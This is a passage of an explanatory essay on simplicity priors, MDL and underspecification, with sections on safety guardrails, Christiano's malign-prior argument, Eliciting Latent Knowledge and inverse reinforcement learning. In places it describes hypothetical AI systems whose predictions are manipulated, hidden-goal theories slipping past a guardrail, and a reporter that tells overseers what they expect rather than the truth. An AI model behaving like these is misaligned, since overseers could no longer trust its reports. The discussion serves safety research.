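In the coin example, this method would score each hypothesis at 1.32 bits instead of using their mixture's score of 1 bit. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose η by the mixture's log loss, as a Bayesian might, they got values of η close to 1 and the predictions didn't improve.

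When the data included the easy points, SafeBayes usually chose a learning rate well below 1, such as 0.4 in the polynomial example, and predicted much better than standard Bayes. It needed about twice as many observations as when the models were correct, which is reasonable because half of the points contained almost no information. When the models were correct, it was only slightly worse than standard Bayes at averaging over models.

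SafeBayes even did better than standard Bayes in one test where the model was correct, a ridge regression with all 50 variables. Under the prior, coefficients would typically be much larger than the true ones. In ridge regression, reducing η has the same effect on the estimated coefficients as increasing the penalty on large ones, so SafeBayes compensated for a prior that penalised them too weakly.

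AIC, BIC and several forms of cross-validation also had severe problems when Grünwald and van Ommen used them to choose the number of variables. Leave-one-out cross-validation worked well for choosing η when they scored it by squared error, but terribly when they scored it by log loss. So testing predictions on new data works only if the score measures the kind of error that matters and suits the hypotheses we want to use.

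Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they deliberately chose a difficult problem, and they say more research is needed to see how often this happens with real data. The failure was milder when the easy points were only close to zero. One commonly recommended prior prevented it until they increased the share of easy points. Still, unequal noise is common, and a user could not have told from the description length that the estimates were bad.

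### Marginal likelihood and trained networks

Lotfi and colleagues prefer their conditional version of the marginal likelihood to the full one for choosing among trained neural networks. They acknowledge that the full version has worked well for tuning Gaussian processes, a flexible form of regression in which a few settings control how smooth the fitted curves are. But they argue that its connection to guarantees like the Occam bound doesn't justify using it to choose or tune models. A guarantee only limits how bad a model can be. Suppose one network has a guaranteed error below 10 percent and a true error of 8 percent, while another has a guaranteed error below 20 percent and a true error of 5 percent. Choosing the one with the better guarantee would give us the worse network.

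### Networks that learn exact rules

Favoring short descriptions should be most likely to help when the data follow an exact rule. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested this with six artificial languages in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. In one, every string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Others contain matching brackets, nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), or sentences from a tiny fragment of English, such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

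For each language, an evolutionary search started with a small recurrent network that read one symbol at a time and already predicted the next with the correct probabilities. The search made random changes to networks and kept those with better scores. The experiment tested whether the search would keep the correct network or replace it with a worse one.

The MDL score was the number of bits needed to describe the network plus its log loss on the training strings. The description listed the network's units and connections and wrote each weight as a fraction, so a weight of 1/10 takes fewer bits than 0.02234, which is 1,117/50,000. Abudy and colleagues compared MDL with two standard penalties, L1, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, and L2, which adds up their squares. They also compared it with using no penalty except a limit on the network's size.

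The table shows how far each selected network's log loss on test strings was above the lowest possible average loss:

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | Size limit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a and b | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Equal numbers of a, b and c | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
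| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

MDL did best on every language. The small negative figure can arise because the test set doesn't contain every possible string. The other methods fitted the training strings better than the correct network did, which is a clear sign of overfitting. MDL also did best, or nearly best, when the search could change only the weights.

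However, MDL didn't always keep an exact solution. On strings with two kinds of bracket, it replaced the correct network, which took 579 bits to describe, with one that took 327. The new network predicted slightly worse, but this made the description of the training strings only about 9 bits longer, so the total, which MDL minimizes, was smaller. With enough extra strings, the worse fit should outweigh the 252 bits saved. For the fragment of English, the network that MDL chose gave some correct symbols a probability of zero. Its test loss would have been infinite if Abudy and colleagues hadn't replaced those zeros with tiny positive numbers.

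The choice of code may also have helped MDL. The search could use building blocks from the correct networks, such as a unit that computes the remainder after division by three. In a code without such units, the correct network might take many more bits to describe, and a rough approximation might then have the shorter total description length.

The test is also easier than learning a language from scratch, since the search started with a correct network. Abudy and colleagues couldn't train networks on the MDL score by gradient descent, the usual method, because the length of a fraction doesn't change smoothly with its value. They did train networks by gradient descent with L1, L2 or no penalty, and these also moved away from the correct solution. But in those runs they fixed the strength of the L1 and L2 penalties, which an engineer would normally tune on held-out data. The experiments therefore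 show that MDL can be a much better penalty than weight size when a short exact rule exists, but not that it would beat a penalty tuned by validation.

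## Choosing a world model by its simplicity

In those comparisons, either the experimenters knew the right answer or the test data came from the same source as the training data. A world model predicts how an environment will behave and what actions will do to it. People who want one often have neither a known answer nor test data from the same source, because they want to know what will happen in conditions that nobody has tried.

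D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Those models may behave very differently in new conditions. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with parameters β, for how fast the disease spreads, and D, for how many days a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference.

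Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day. Two diseases fit that rate equally well, one with a transmission rate β of 0.3 per day and an infectious period D of 10 days, and another with β = 1.2 and D = 1. At the peak, the first would have 30 percent of the population infected at once, and the second only 1.5 percent. Held-out data from the same weeks can't distinguish them, and neither can description length, since both pairs of numbers take about as many bits to state. Epidemiologists need other evidence, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

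D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies got about 75.9 percent of ordinary test images right, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on ordinary images poorly predicted its score on pixelated ones. If the training photographs had simply been misleading, the copies should all have failed in the same way.

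D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing models directly under the conditions that matter, for example on images from a new type of camera. That is good advice when we can create those conditions safely, but we can't safely test whether an action would cause a catastrophe. In that case we have to choose between the models by something other than test results, and simplicity is the usual candidate.

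### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, make simplicity part of a safety proposal. They want to build a "Scientist AI", a system that explains data and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals. It could be used as a guardrail for another AI system, estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if the estimate is too high.

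The design has two parts. A world model generates theories and weights them by Bayes' rule, starting from a simplicity prior. An inference machine, which is a neural network, then answers questions by approximating the average prediction of all the theories.

The averaging is meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose two theories are equally long and fit the data equally well, but an action has a 90 percent chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other. An ordinary training method might settle on either theory. The average chance of harm is 45 percent, so the guardrail would block the action.

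Now suppose that the theory predicting harm takes 10 more bits to state. Its weight falls by a factor of 1,024, and the estimated risk drops to 0.09 percent. A guardrail with a limit of 1 percent would allow the action. A change of programming language can easily reverse a difference as small as 10 bits. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and leave it open. They also suggest rejecting actions that are dangerous under any sufficiently plausible theory, but the prior still helps determine which theories are plausible enough.

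In practice, the preference wouldn't be purely for short theories, because computing power is limited. The equations of quantum physics are short, but nobody can use them directly to predict how a large molecule behaves. Bengio and colleagues expect their system to rely on the approximations of chemistry in such cases, even though those approximations take more bits to state. Finzi and colleagues give a similar example from Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules determine how a grid of cells changes. Someone with limited computing power does better by learning about the shapes that emerge and move across the grid than by applying the rules to every cell.

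In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the safety argument mathematically for harms that would require a predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They prove that the probability of training such a predictor is at most C × R. Here R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up, before training, of any group of predictors with about the same training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. They argue that R is tiny because coordinated errors are rare, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

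This theorem addresses the gap between the trained predictor and the ideal Bayesian posterior, but not how well the posterior matches the world. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior recognises the relevant dangers. They also assume that a correct causal model is among the candidates, which rules out the kind of misspecification that made Bayesian methods go wrong in the regression and classification examples. They defend this assumption by arguing that their language allows theories of any length. But when several theories fit a finite data set equally well, the choice between them depends on the prior, and their example of a suitable prior favours short descriptions.

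### Accurate directions from an impossible map

None of this would matter much if a model that predicts well enough had to contain a sound picture of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it does, using taxi rides in Manhattan. The researchers represented the streets as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links and turned rides into lists of directions. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far.

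Getting the next step right is weak evidence that a model tracks the state of a game. Consider a game in which players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, but it suggests only legal moves until some column fills up, which covers more than 99 percent of positions.

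Vafa and colleagues therefore added a harder test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model with a sound map should allow the same continuations after both. They also tested what happened when they forced the model to take random detours. They trained models on shortest routes, on shortest routes after randomly altering the street lengths, and on random walks:

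| Training routes | Legal next turn | Same continuations from same place | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% of turns | Detour at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the routes of the random-walk model, the best of the three. It contained streets pointing in impossible directions and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. Occasional errors alone don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the reconstruction stayed much closer to Manhattan.

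The failure doesn't count against a simplicity prior. Listing the ends, direction and rough length of every street would take less than 50 kilobytes, and a short program could then find the routes. With more than 100 million turns to predict, a reasoner who compared programs by description length would have good reason to choose the map, but the training method didn't find it. Training on more varied routes helped a great deal, so part of the remedy was better data.

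### Kepler or Newton

It is less clear that simplicity would pick the right model for planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it accurately predicted the paths of planets even in solar systems it hadn't been trained on. To test whether it had also learned Newton's mechanics, they used what they call an inductive bias probe. They trained the model further on small artificial data sets in which the answer depended only on the state of the system, here the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. They repeated this many times and checked whether the model generalised as if the answer depended on the state.

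The transformer generalised only weakly in this way. When Vafa and colleagues trained it to predict the force on each planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed between samples of solar systems. They conclude that it had learned rules of thumb.

But predicting these orbits doesn't require forces. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every planet followed an ellipse, as Kepler's laws describe. A program based on Kepler's laws and one based on Newton's would make the same predictions for all the orbits, including the held-out ones. Their predictions would differ for a solar system in which the planets noticeably disturb each other's orbits. Which program is shorter depends on the language and on how much of the calculation we include, so it isn't obvious that a simplicity prior would favor Newton's on these data alone.

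*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to details of the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and the network began with unrelated random codes for neighbouring bins. It never fully learned which bins were close together. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions off the trained codes, a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that can't represent distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

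Liu and colleagues used exact coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. A transformer that could look back over a long stretch of the orbit then fitted ellipses. When they let it see only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force. The reason is that, over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

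A model that sees only the last two positions therefore needs the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

This is convincing evidence that transformers can learn Newtonian mechanics. It also shows that what they learn depends heavily on choices made before training. Smoothness in space and dependence on the recent past are general assumptions that suit much of physics, but neither is a preference for short descriptions. Liu and colleagues could also recognise the right model because Newtonian mechanics was already known.

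### Priors that experience never corrects

A predictor can recover from a poor choice of language because the data keep arriving whatever it predicts. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that an agent may never recover from a bad prior, because the data it receives depend on its actions. They studied AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which predicts the results of its actions with a mixture like Solomonoff's and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

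Suppose an agent can sit still for a reward of 0.1 per step, or explore and soon earn 1 per step. We can choose a universal language in which a very short program describes a world just like the real one, except that doing anything other than sitting still leads to zero reward forever. If the prior odds are 19 to 1 in favor of this hypothesis over the true one, the expected reward from exploring is at most 1/20, or 0.05, per step, so the agent sits still. Both hypotheses predict exactly what it then observes, so the odds stay at 19 to 1 and it never explores.

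Leike and Hutter proved that a prior like this exists for every computable policy that keeps expected reward above some fixed minimum. The agent perfectly predicts what it will see while sitting still, so held-out testing wouldn't reveal the problem. Someone would have to make it explore, which would be a disaster if the pessimistic hypothesis were true.

The Scientist AI doesn't choose actions to earn rewards, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But a guardrail would have a similar problem. If it blocks a harmless kind of action, nobody sees that the action would have done no harm, so the mistake may go uncorrected.

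### The argument that the universal prior is malign

In the 2016 post *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's simplicity prior could give a lot of weight to programs whose predictions someone has deliberately manipulated. That prior is a mixture over every program, however long it takes to run.

Suppose we use the mixture to predict a sensor's readings. One program that predicts them correctly simulates our universe from its basic laws and then picks out the sensor. The laws may be short, but the universe is vast, so specifying where the sensor is could take many bits.

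Another program simulates a different universe with simple laws and prints whatever appears at some easily described place in it. Intelligent beings might evolve there and work out that people in other universes make decisions with a simplicity prior. They could take control of the place the program reads from, write down our sensor readings so far, and continue them correctly until we rely on a prediction for an important decision. Then they would write whatever leads us to the decision they want.

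The crucial claim is that such a program could be more probable than the honest one. To use invented numbers, suppose the honest program needs 400 bits for its laws and 300 to find the sensor, while the other needs 400 for its laws and 50 for the place it reads from. Its inhabitants can't target everyone, so suppose they spread their efforts over 2^100 important decisions, which adds another 100 bits. The manipulated program then totals 550 bits against the honest program's 700, so it starts out 2^150 times more probable. It is shorter because its inhabitants consider only sensors that matter to an important decision, while the honest program has to pick ours out from every place in the universe.

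Both programs predict perfectly until the decision, so the odds between them don't change. This is the worst form of underspecification, because someone has chosen to make the models diverge exactly where we can't accept a mistake.

The conclusion depends on numbers that nobody knows. The argument also assumes that the inhabitants would find the effort worthwhile. They would have to work out which universal language we use, and groups with opposing aims might cancel each other out. If we knew about the manipulation and ignored the predictions, they would gain nothing.

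A more practical objection is that no real predictor can run programs that simulate whole universes. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior builds this limit into the theory by penalising running time as well as length, adding roughly one bit each time the running time doubles. A simulation of 10^120 steps would then be penalised by about 400 extra bits. A faithful simulation of our own universe would face the same kind of penalty, so the prior would probably favour approximations that need less computation and contain no civilisations. I think this is a good answer to the story about other universes, but it doesn't rule out a more ordinary version in which a large network learns to plan and predicts well during training for reasons of its own.

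Another repair is to require agreement among hypotheses. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, describes a learner that imitates a person. It keeps a set of its most probable hypotheses, acts only to the extent that they agree, and otherwise asks the person what to do. As long as the set includes the honest hypothesis, a manipulated one can't determine the learner's actions alone, and it loses weight when the person's answer contradicts it. But with a gap of 150 bits, including the honest hypothesis would require the learner to keep every hypothesis down to 2^−150 times the weight of the leading one, and to ask for help far more often.

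In 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons to expect that hypotheses with hidden goals would get little weight in a Scientist AI. Instructions for pursuing a goal make a theory longer and so less probable, and computing power used for scheming is unavailable for prediction. The first reason applies to a theory that consists of the truth plus a hidden agenda, but not to Christiano's scenario, in which the manipulators evolve from simple laws and don't need to appear in the program. The second is stronger, because it resembles the speed prior. Bengio and colleagues say the problem needs more research.

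The 2026 paper adds that a posterior can include theories about malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If such a theory became dominant, questions about the system's explanations should reveal it, and the theory would predict harm, which would make the guardrail more cautious. This argument is reasonable for a theory in which a malicious agent lives in our world, but in Christiano's scenario the agent writes the predictions, so it could predict that a harmful action is safe.

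### Two reporters

A simpler explanation can also be wrong without anyone plotting to make it so. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, gives an example in which an AI system predicts what a camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The image would then look normal, though the predictor may represent the theft internally because it needs to forecast the image.

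We could train a second program, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the training answers in cases they believe they can judge. One possible reporter translates the predictor's information about the diamond into plain language. Another works out what a person looking at the camera image would answer. The two agree when people judge correctly, but when a thief fools the camera, the first reporter answers no and the second answers yes.

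A preference for short programs may favour the second reporter. The instructions for translating the predictor's concepts get longer as those concepts differ more from ours, but a program that imitates human judgement doesn't grow in the same way. If the predictor already models people, the second reporter can also reuse that model.

Mistakes in the training answers make this worse. Suppose people answered 10,000 questions and a hidden trick fooled them on 20. The translating reporter gives different answers to those 20, and listing the exceptions takes about 205 bits. The imitating reporter reproduces the mistakes, so its total description is shorter unless its program is more than about 205 bits longer than the translating reporter's. Held-out questions would also favour the imitating reporter, because the same people would supply the answers.

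Penalising running time might help, since simulating a person's reasoning could be slower than looking up a fact the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor has already computed what people will think, looking that up may be just as fast.

Bengio and colleagues try to avoid the problem by changing the data. Their system would record most text as "someone wrote X" and treat "X is true" as a possible cause of the writing, with its own probability. They expect true causes to win because one fact can explain many statements. Suppose 1,000 people each write that a bridge is safe, and each could just as easily have written the opposite. Without a common cause, their statements take about 1,000 bits to encode. If the bridge is safe and people are right 99 percent of the time, the statements take about 15 bits, plus the bits needed to state that the bridge is safe.

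However, "people believe that the bridge is safe" explains the statements just as well and is about as short. The data would also include some direct measurements, which can separate the two explanations. If an inspector's instruments show cracks, a theory in which the bridge is safe needs an extra explanation for the readings. Bengio and colleagues treat the expected advantage of factual explanations as an assumption to test, and they acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The problem remains hardest for questions where nobody can take a measurement, because a widespread mistake and a widely known fact then produce the same statements.

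## Inferring human preferences with a simplicity prior

No instrument measures what a person wants, so an AI system that acts on someone's behalf may have to infer it from what the person does. Inverse reinforcement learning aims to do this. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total, whereas inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function given the behaviour.

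To infer people's preferences from their behaviour, we have to assume something about how they turn goals into actions. The simplest assumption is that they always choose the best action. Another, called Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes. It makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value to the person, including its later consequences, and β measures how reliably they choose well. With β = 1, someone who values refusing a slice of cake one unit more than eating it will refuse 73 percent of the time.

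Suppose Ann says every morning that she is on a diet, but eats the cake that someone offers her every evening. A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that she prefers eating the cake. Under that assumption, if she valued refusing it one unit more than eating it, the chance that she would eat it 20 evenings in a row would be less than one in 100 billion.

Random noise may explain some mistakes, but it can't explain the ones people make again and again. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) mentions a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student didn't want to miss it. To infer the reward function correctly, we also have to infer the planner, the procedure that turns the person's goals into behaviour, including its biases.

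### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't separate the planner from the reward. They assume that the observer knows the person's policy, a rule for what the person would do in every situation. Ann's policy can include what she would say. A planner is any function that turns reward functions into policies, and a planner and a reward function are compatible with Ann's policy if the planner turns that reward function into her policy.

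Every reward function is compatible with Ann's policy, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that returns her policy whatever reward function it receives.

A machine that acts for her could do badly because of this ignorance. Its regret is the difference between the highest total reward it could have received and the total it did receive. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. The theorem shows that whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest possible.

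Comparing a reward function with its reverse shows why. Suppose that on each of ten evenings the machine decides whether to serve Ann cake. If she likes cake, each evening with it is worth 1 and each evening without it is worth −1. If she would rather not have it, the signs are reversed. The totals run from −10 to 10, so the largest possible regret is 20. If the machine serves cake on c evenings, its regret is 20 − 2c in the first case and 2c in the second. These add up to 20, so at least one is 10 or more, which is at least half the largest possible regret.

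Like the no-free-lunch theorems for prediction, these results aren't surprising, because they allow any planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that the usual remedy, preferring simple hypotheses, fails here.

### Three short explanations of anything

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" measures the simplicity of a planner and a reward function together by their Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that produces both. For any policy, three "degenerate" pairs are compatible with it and come close to the shortest possible length.

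An indifferent planner returns Ann's policy whatever the reward, so its reward function can be zero everywhere. A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so it reproduces her policy if the reward is 1 for doing what Ann would do and 0 for anything else. An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, so it reproduces her policy if we negate the greedy planner's reward function.

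The proof that these pairs are short starts from the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. Apply its planner to its reward function, and the result is Ann's policy. Then build the indifferent planner from that policy and attach a reward of zero. If the extra instructions for these steps take at most c bits, then

K(indifferent planner, zero reward) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

The same reasoning works for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. The instructions only have to apply one function to another, search for a maximum, or change a sign, so c should be small in any ordinary programming language.

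A similar argument shows that every planner-reward pair has a counterpart of nearly the same length with the opposite reward function. The counterpart's planner reverses the reward function it receives and then plans as the original did, so both pairs produce the same behavior.

### Six accounts of a slice of cake

Suppose the shortest program for Ann's policy takes 1,000 bits. Any compatible pair becomes a program for that policy once we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. If that instruction takes 5 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 995 bits.

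| How Ann plans | What she wants | Bits | What a machine acting in her place would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows her policy whatever she wants | Nothing | 1,010 | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what she does | 1,020 | Eat the cake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Not to do what she does | 1,030 | Anything Ann wouldn't do |
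| Perfectly | To eat cake and to be thought to diet | 1,050 | Eat the cake and talk about dieting |
| Well, but gives in to whatever is in front of her | To lose weight | 1,100 | Refuse the cake |
| As in the row above, after reversing her reward | To gain weight | 1,105 | Eat as much cake as possible |

Most people who know Ann would probably choose the fifth account. A simplicity prior makes the indifferent pair 2^90 (about 10^27) times more probable.

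If a machine maximised the average reward over all six accounts, the indifferent pair wouldn't affect its choice, because that pair's reward is zero. The greedy pair would decide the outcome, because it is about 1,000 times more probable than the anti-greedy pair, which partly cancels it, and about 10^24 times more probable than the account in which Ann wants to lose weight. So the machine would copy Ann and eat the cake.

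Of the last two accounts, the one in which Ann wants to lose weight is 5 bits shorter and so 32 times as probable. If these were the only two candidates, the machine would refuse the cake, because the weighted average of two opposite rewards has the same sign as the more probable one. But which account is shorter depends on the language. If the language had a built-in instruction for minimising but none for maximising, the reversed account might be shorter.

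Cross-validation can't help us choose between the six accounts. If we leave out any one evening, all six predict cake with certainty, so each has a log loss of zero. Their log loss is also zero on everything Ann says about her diet. Only their lengths differ, and no later observation of Ann's behaviour will separate them.

Other measures of simplicity have the same weakness. Penalising running time, as the speed prior does, has little effect on the indifferent planner, because it only has to run Ann's policy. Limiting the length of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, doesn't work either, because one half of every degenerate pair is almost empty. Requiring both halves to be about equally long also fails because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, we could meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

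### Whether the true account is longer

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true account is longer than the degenerate ones, and they support this with informal arguments rather than a proof.

One argument is that human biases are complicated. In anchoring experiments, people who had just thought about the last digits of their social security number offered prices for goods that varied with those digits. The true account has to specify how strong this effect is for each kind of product and each person, not just that it exists.

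People's judgements about rationality also vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Specifying one way of dividing behaviour into goals and mistakes therefore takes information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for making this division and haven't found one.

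The argument from complicated biases isn't enough by itself, because the degenerate pairs must reproduce those biases too. The indifferent planner contains the shortest program for Ann's policy, and that program might work by calculating what Ann wants and then distorting the plan as she does. If so, the degenerate account already contains the true one, which could be the shortest of all.

The argument about dividing behaviour into goals and mistakes is better. It is a mistake to pay more for chocolate because of a social security number, but not because it tastes better. A program that predicts what someone will pay must include how the price depends on the taste and on the number, but not which of the two influences is a mistake. The true account must also include which influences are mistakes in everything the person does, so it is longer unless there is a short way to work this out from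 the policy.

There probably isn't, because there was no evolutionary pressure to keep goals and biases in separate parts of the brain, but nobody has proved this. The result about reversed rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture.

The size of the constants is also a problem for the argument. A reviewer for the 2018 NIPS conference, where the paper appeared, complained that the constant in the submitted draft could be large and asked for an upper limit. If c were 200 bits in the cake example, the theorem would guarantee only that the degenerate pairs take at most 1,195 bits, which is more than the 1,100 the true account takes. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation of why the true account should be complex.

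The published version defines a language as reasonable if the steps in the proof take few bits in it, and we have to judge how few is enough. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that a language built for the purpose could encode the true pair as the single bit "0". But to design such a language, someone would already have to know what the person wants.

### Why the same problem is harmless in physics

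Physical theories also have alternatives that make the same predictions. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour general relativity over this theory, so we need something like Occam's razor to reject the angels. But an engineer who believed in them would build the same satellites, so the choice makes no practical difference, except perhaps to someone who cares about the angels' welfare.

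A machine that maximises an inferred reward function is different, because it acts on the reward function, which the predictions don't determine. A comment under the post describes a system that infers that people don't really want coffee and drink it only because of some limitation. It could similarly infer that people really want heroin, since those who try it behave as if they do, and that not trying it is a mistake. With the right assumptions about human error, either theory can predict everything that people do.

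The difference matters even more if the machine can change the person. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent that presses one button until someone else flips a switch, then presses another. The agent may want to press whichever button the switch selects, in which case flipping the switch does no harm. Or it may want to press only the first button, in which case flipping the switch hijacks it. An observer who knows everything the agent will do still can't tell whether flipping the switch harms it. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about advertising, where a system might manipulate people into buying a product and then conclude that they like it.

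### Learning people's biases from data

The impossibility result allows the planner to be any function, so stronger assumptions might avoid it. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That isn't enough on its own, because someone who always minimises the reversed reward also plans consistently. So they also either assumed that the person is close to rational or used a set of tasks with known rewards.

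The experiments tested these ideas on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids with walls, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of these people planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, misjudged the risk of slipping, or gave in to a small reward on the way to a larger one. Each type also had a noisy version, for twelve in all.

A neural network learned the planner from 8,000 demonstrations. To score an inferred reward function, the researchers calculated what a perfect planner would earn by pursuing it, as a share of the most it could have earned. They also moved the walls and tested how well each method predicted the simulated person's next action. The table gives averages over the twelve types:

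| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Share of possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 59% | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 59% | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 60% | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and reward together, starting from a near-perfect planner | 61% | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and reward together from scratch | 69% | 2.6% |
| Use an exact planning formula, assuming near-perfect planning | 24% | 71.9% |

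Choosing a method by its held-out predictions would have meant learning everything from scratch, which earned almost nothing. It earned the same 2.6 percent for all twelve types, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on whose behaviour the network had seen. We would expect this if the predictions came entirely from the planner, as they do with the indifferent planner.

The exact formula predicted actions worst, but it earned 98.1 percent of the possible reward when the simulated person planned perfectly. This may be partly because several actions are often equally good, so a method can infer the goal without predicting which one the person will take.

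Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming perfect planning or Boltzmann rationality. But Shah and colleagues consider this gain small compared with the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner. When people planned perfectly, the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9 percent, while the exact planner earned 98.1 percent. The researchers conclude that practical methods will need some assumptions about human biases for the foreseeable future.

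They needed to know the true rewards, which they had written themselves, to discover that the best predictor had the wrong goals. Nobody knows the true rewards of real people, so nobody can fill in the last column of the table for them.

Knowing a person's bias can even help us infer their preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a hole and two rewards of different sizes. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so we can't tell from their behaviour which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to go for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

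### Small errors in the assumed planner

Assuming a planner makes the problem solvable, but the assumption will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard assumptions can tolerate. Perfect planning tolerates none, but Boltzmann rationality tolerates some. If we assume Boltzmann rationality and the person only chooses the best actions most often and never rules any action out, the reward function we infer will still have the right best actions. It also doesn't matter if we get β wrong.

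But both assumptions fail if we misjudge the person's discount factor, which is how much they value a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. In 2022 Skalse and Abate expected a small error in this number to do little damage. Their sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), proves that this isn't guaranteed.

Suppose, for example, that we think Ann's discount factor is 0.95 when it is really 0.94. We could add to her inferred reward function a bonus of 950 for entering some room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At 0.95 the penalty is worth 950 when she enters, so the two terms cancel and we would expect her to behave the same. We therefore can't rule out from her actions that these terms belong in her reward function. But at 0.94 the penalty is worth only 940, so a machine that uses the inferred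 reward with the correct discount factor gains 10 from every visit. If we multiply both terms by a thousand, they still cancel at 0.95, but each visit now gains 10,000, and the machine may do little except walk in and out of the room.

The theorem is about the worst case, which a simplicity prior could help avoid. Such a prior would leave out the bonus and penalty, because they make the reward function longer without improving the fit. In the 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate make a related point about sparse reward functions, which have rewards in only a few places. If the true reward function is probably sparse and the method looks for sparse ones, then errors in the assumed planner matter only if they can cause confusion between two sparse reward functions. Whether people's goals are sparse is an empirical question, like whether real problems favour short rules.

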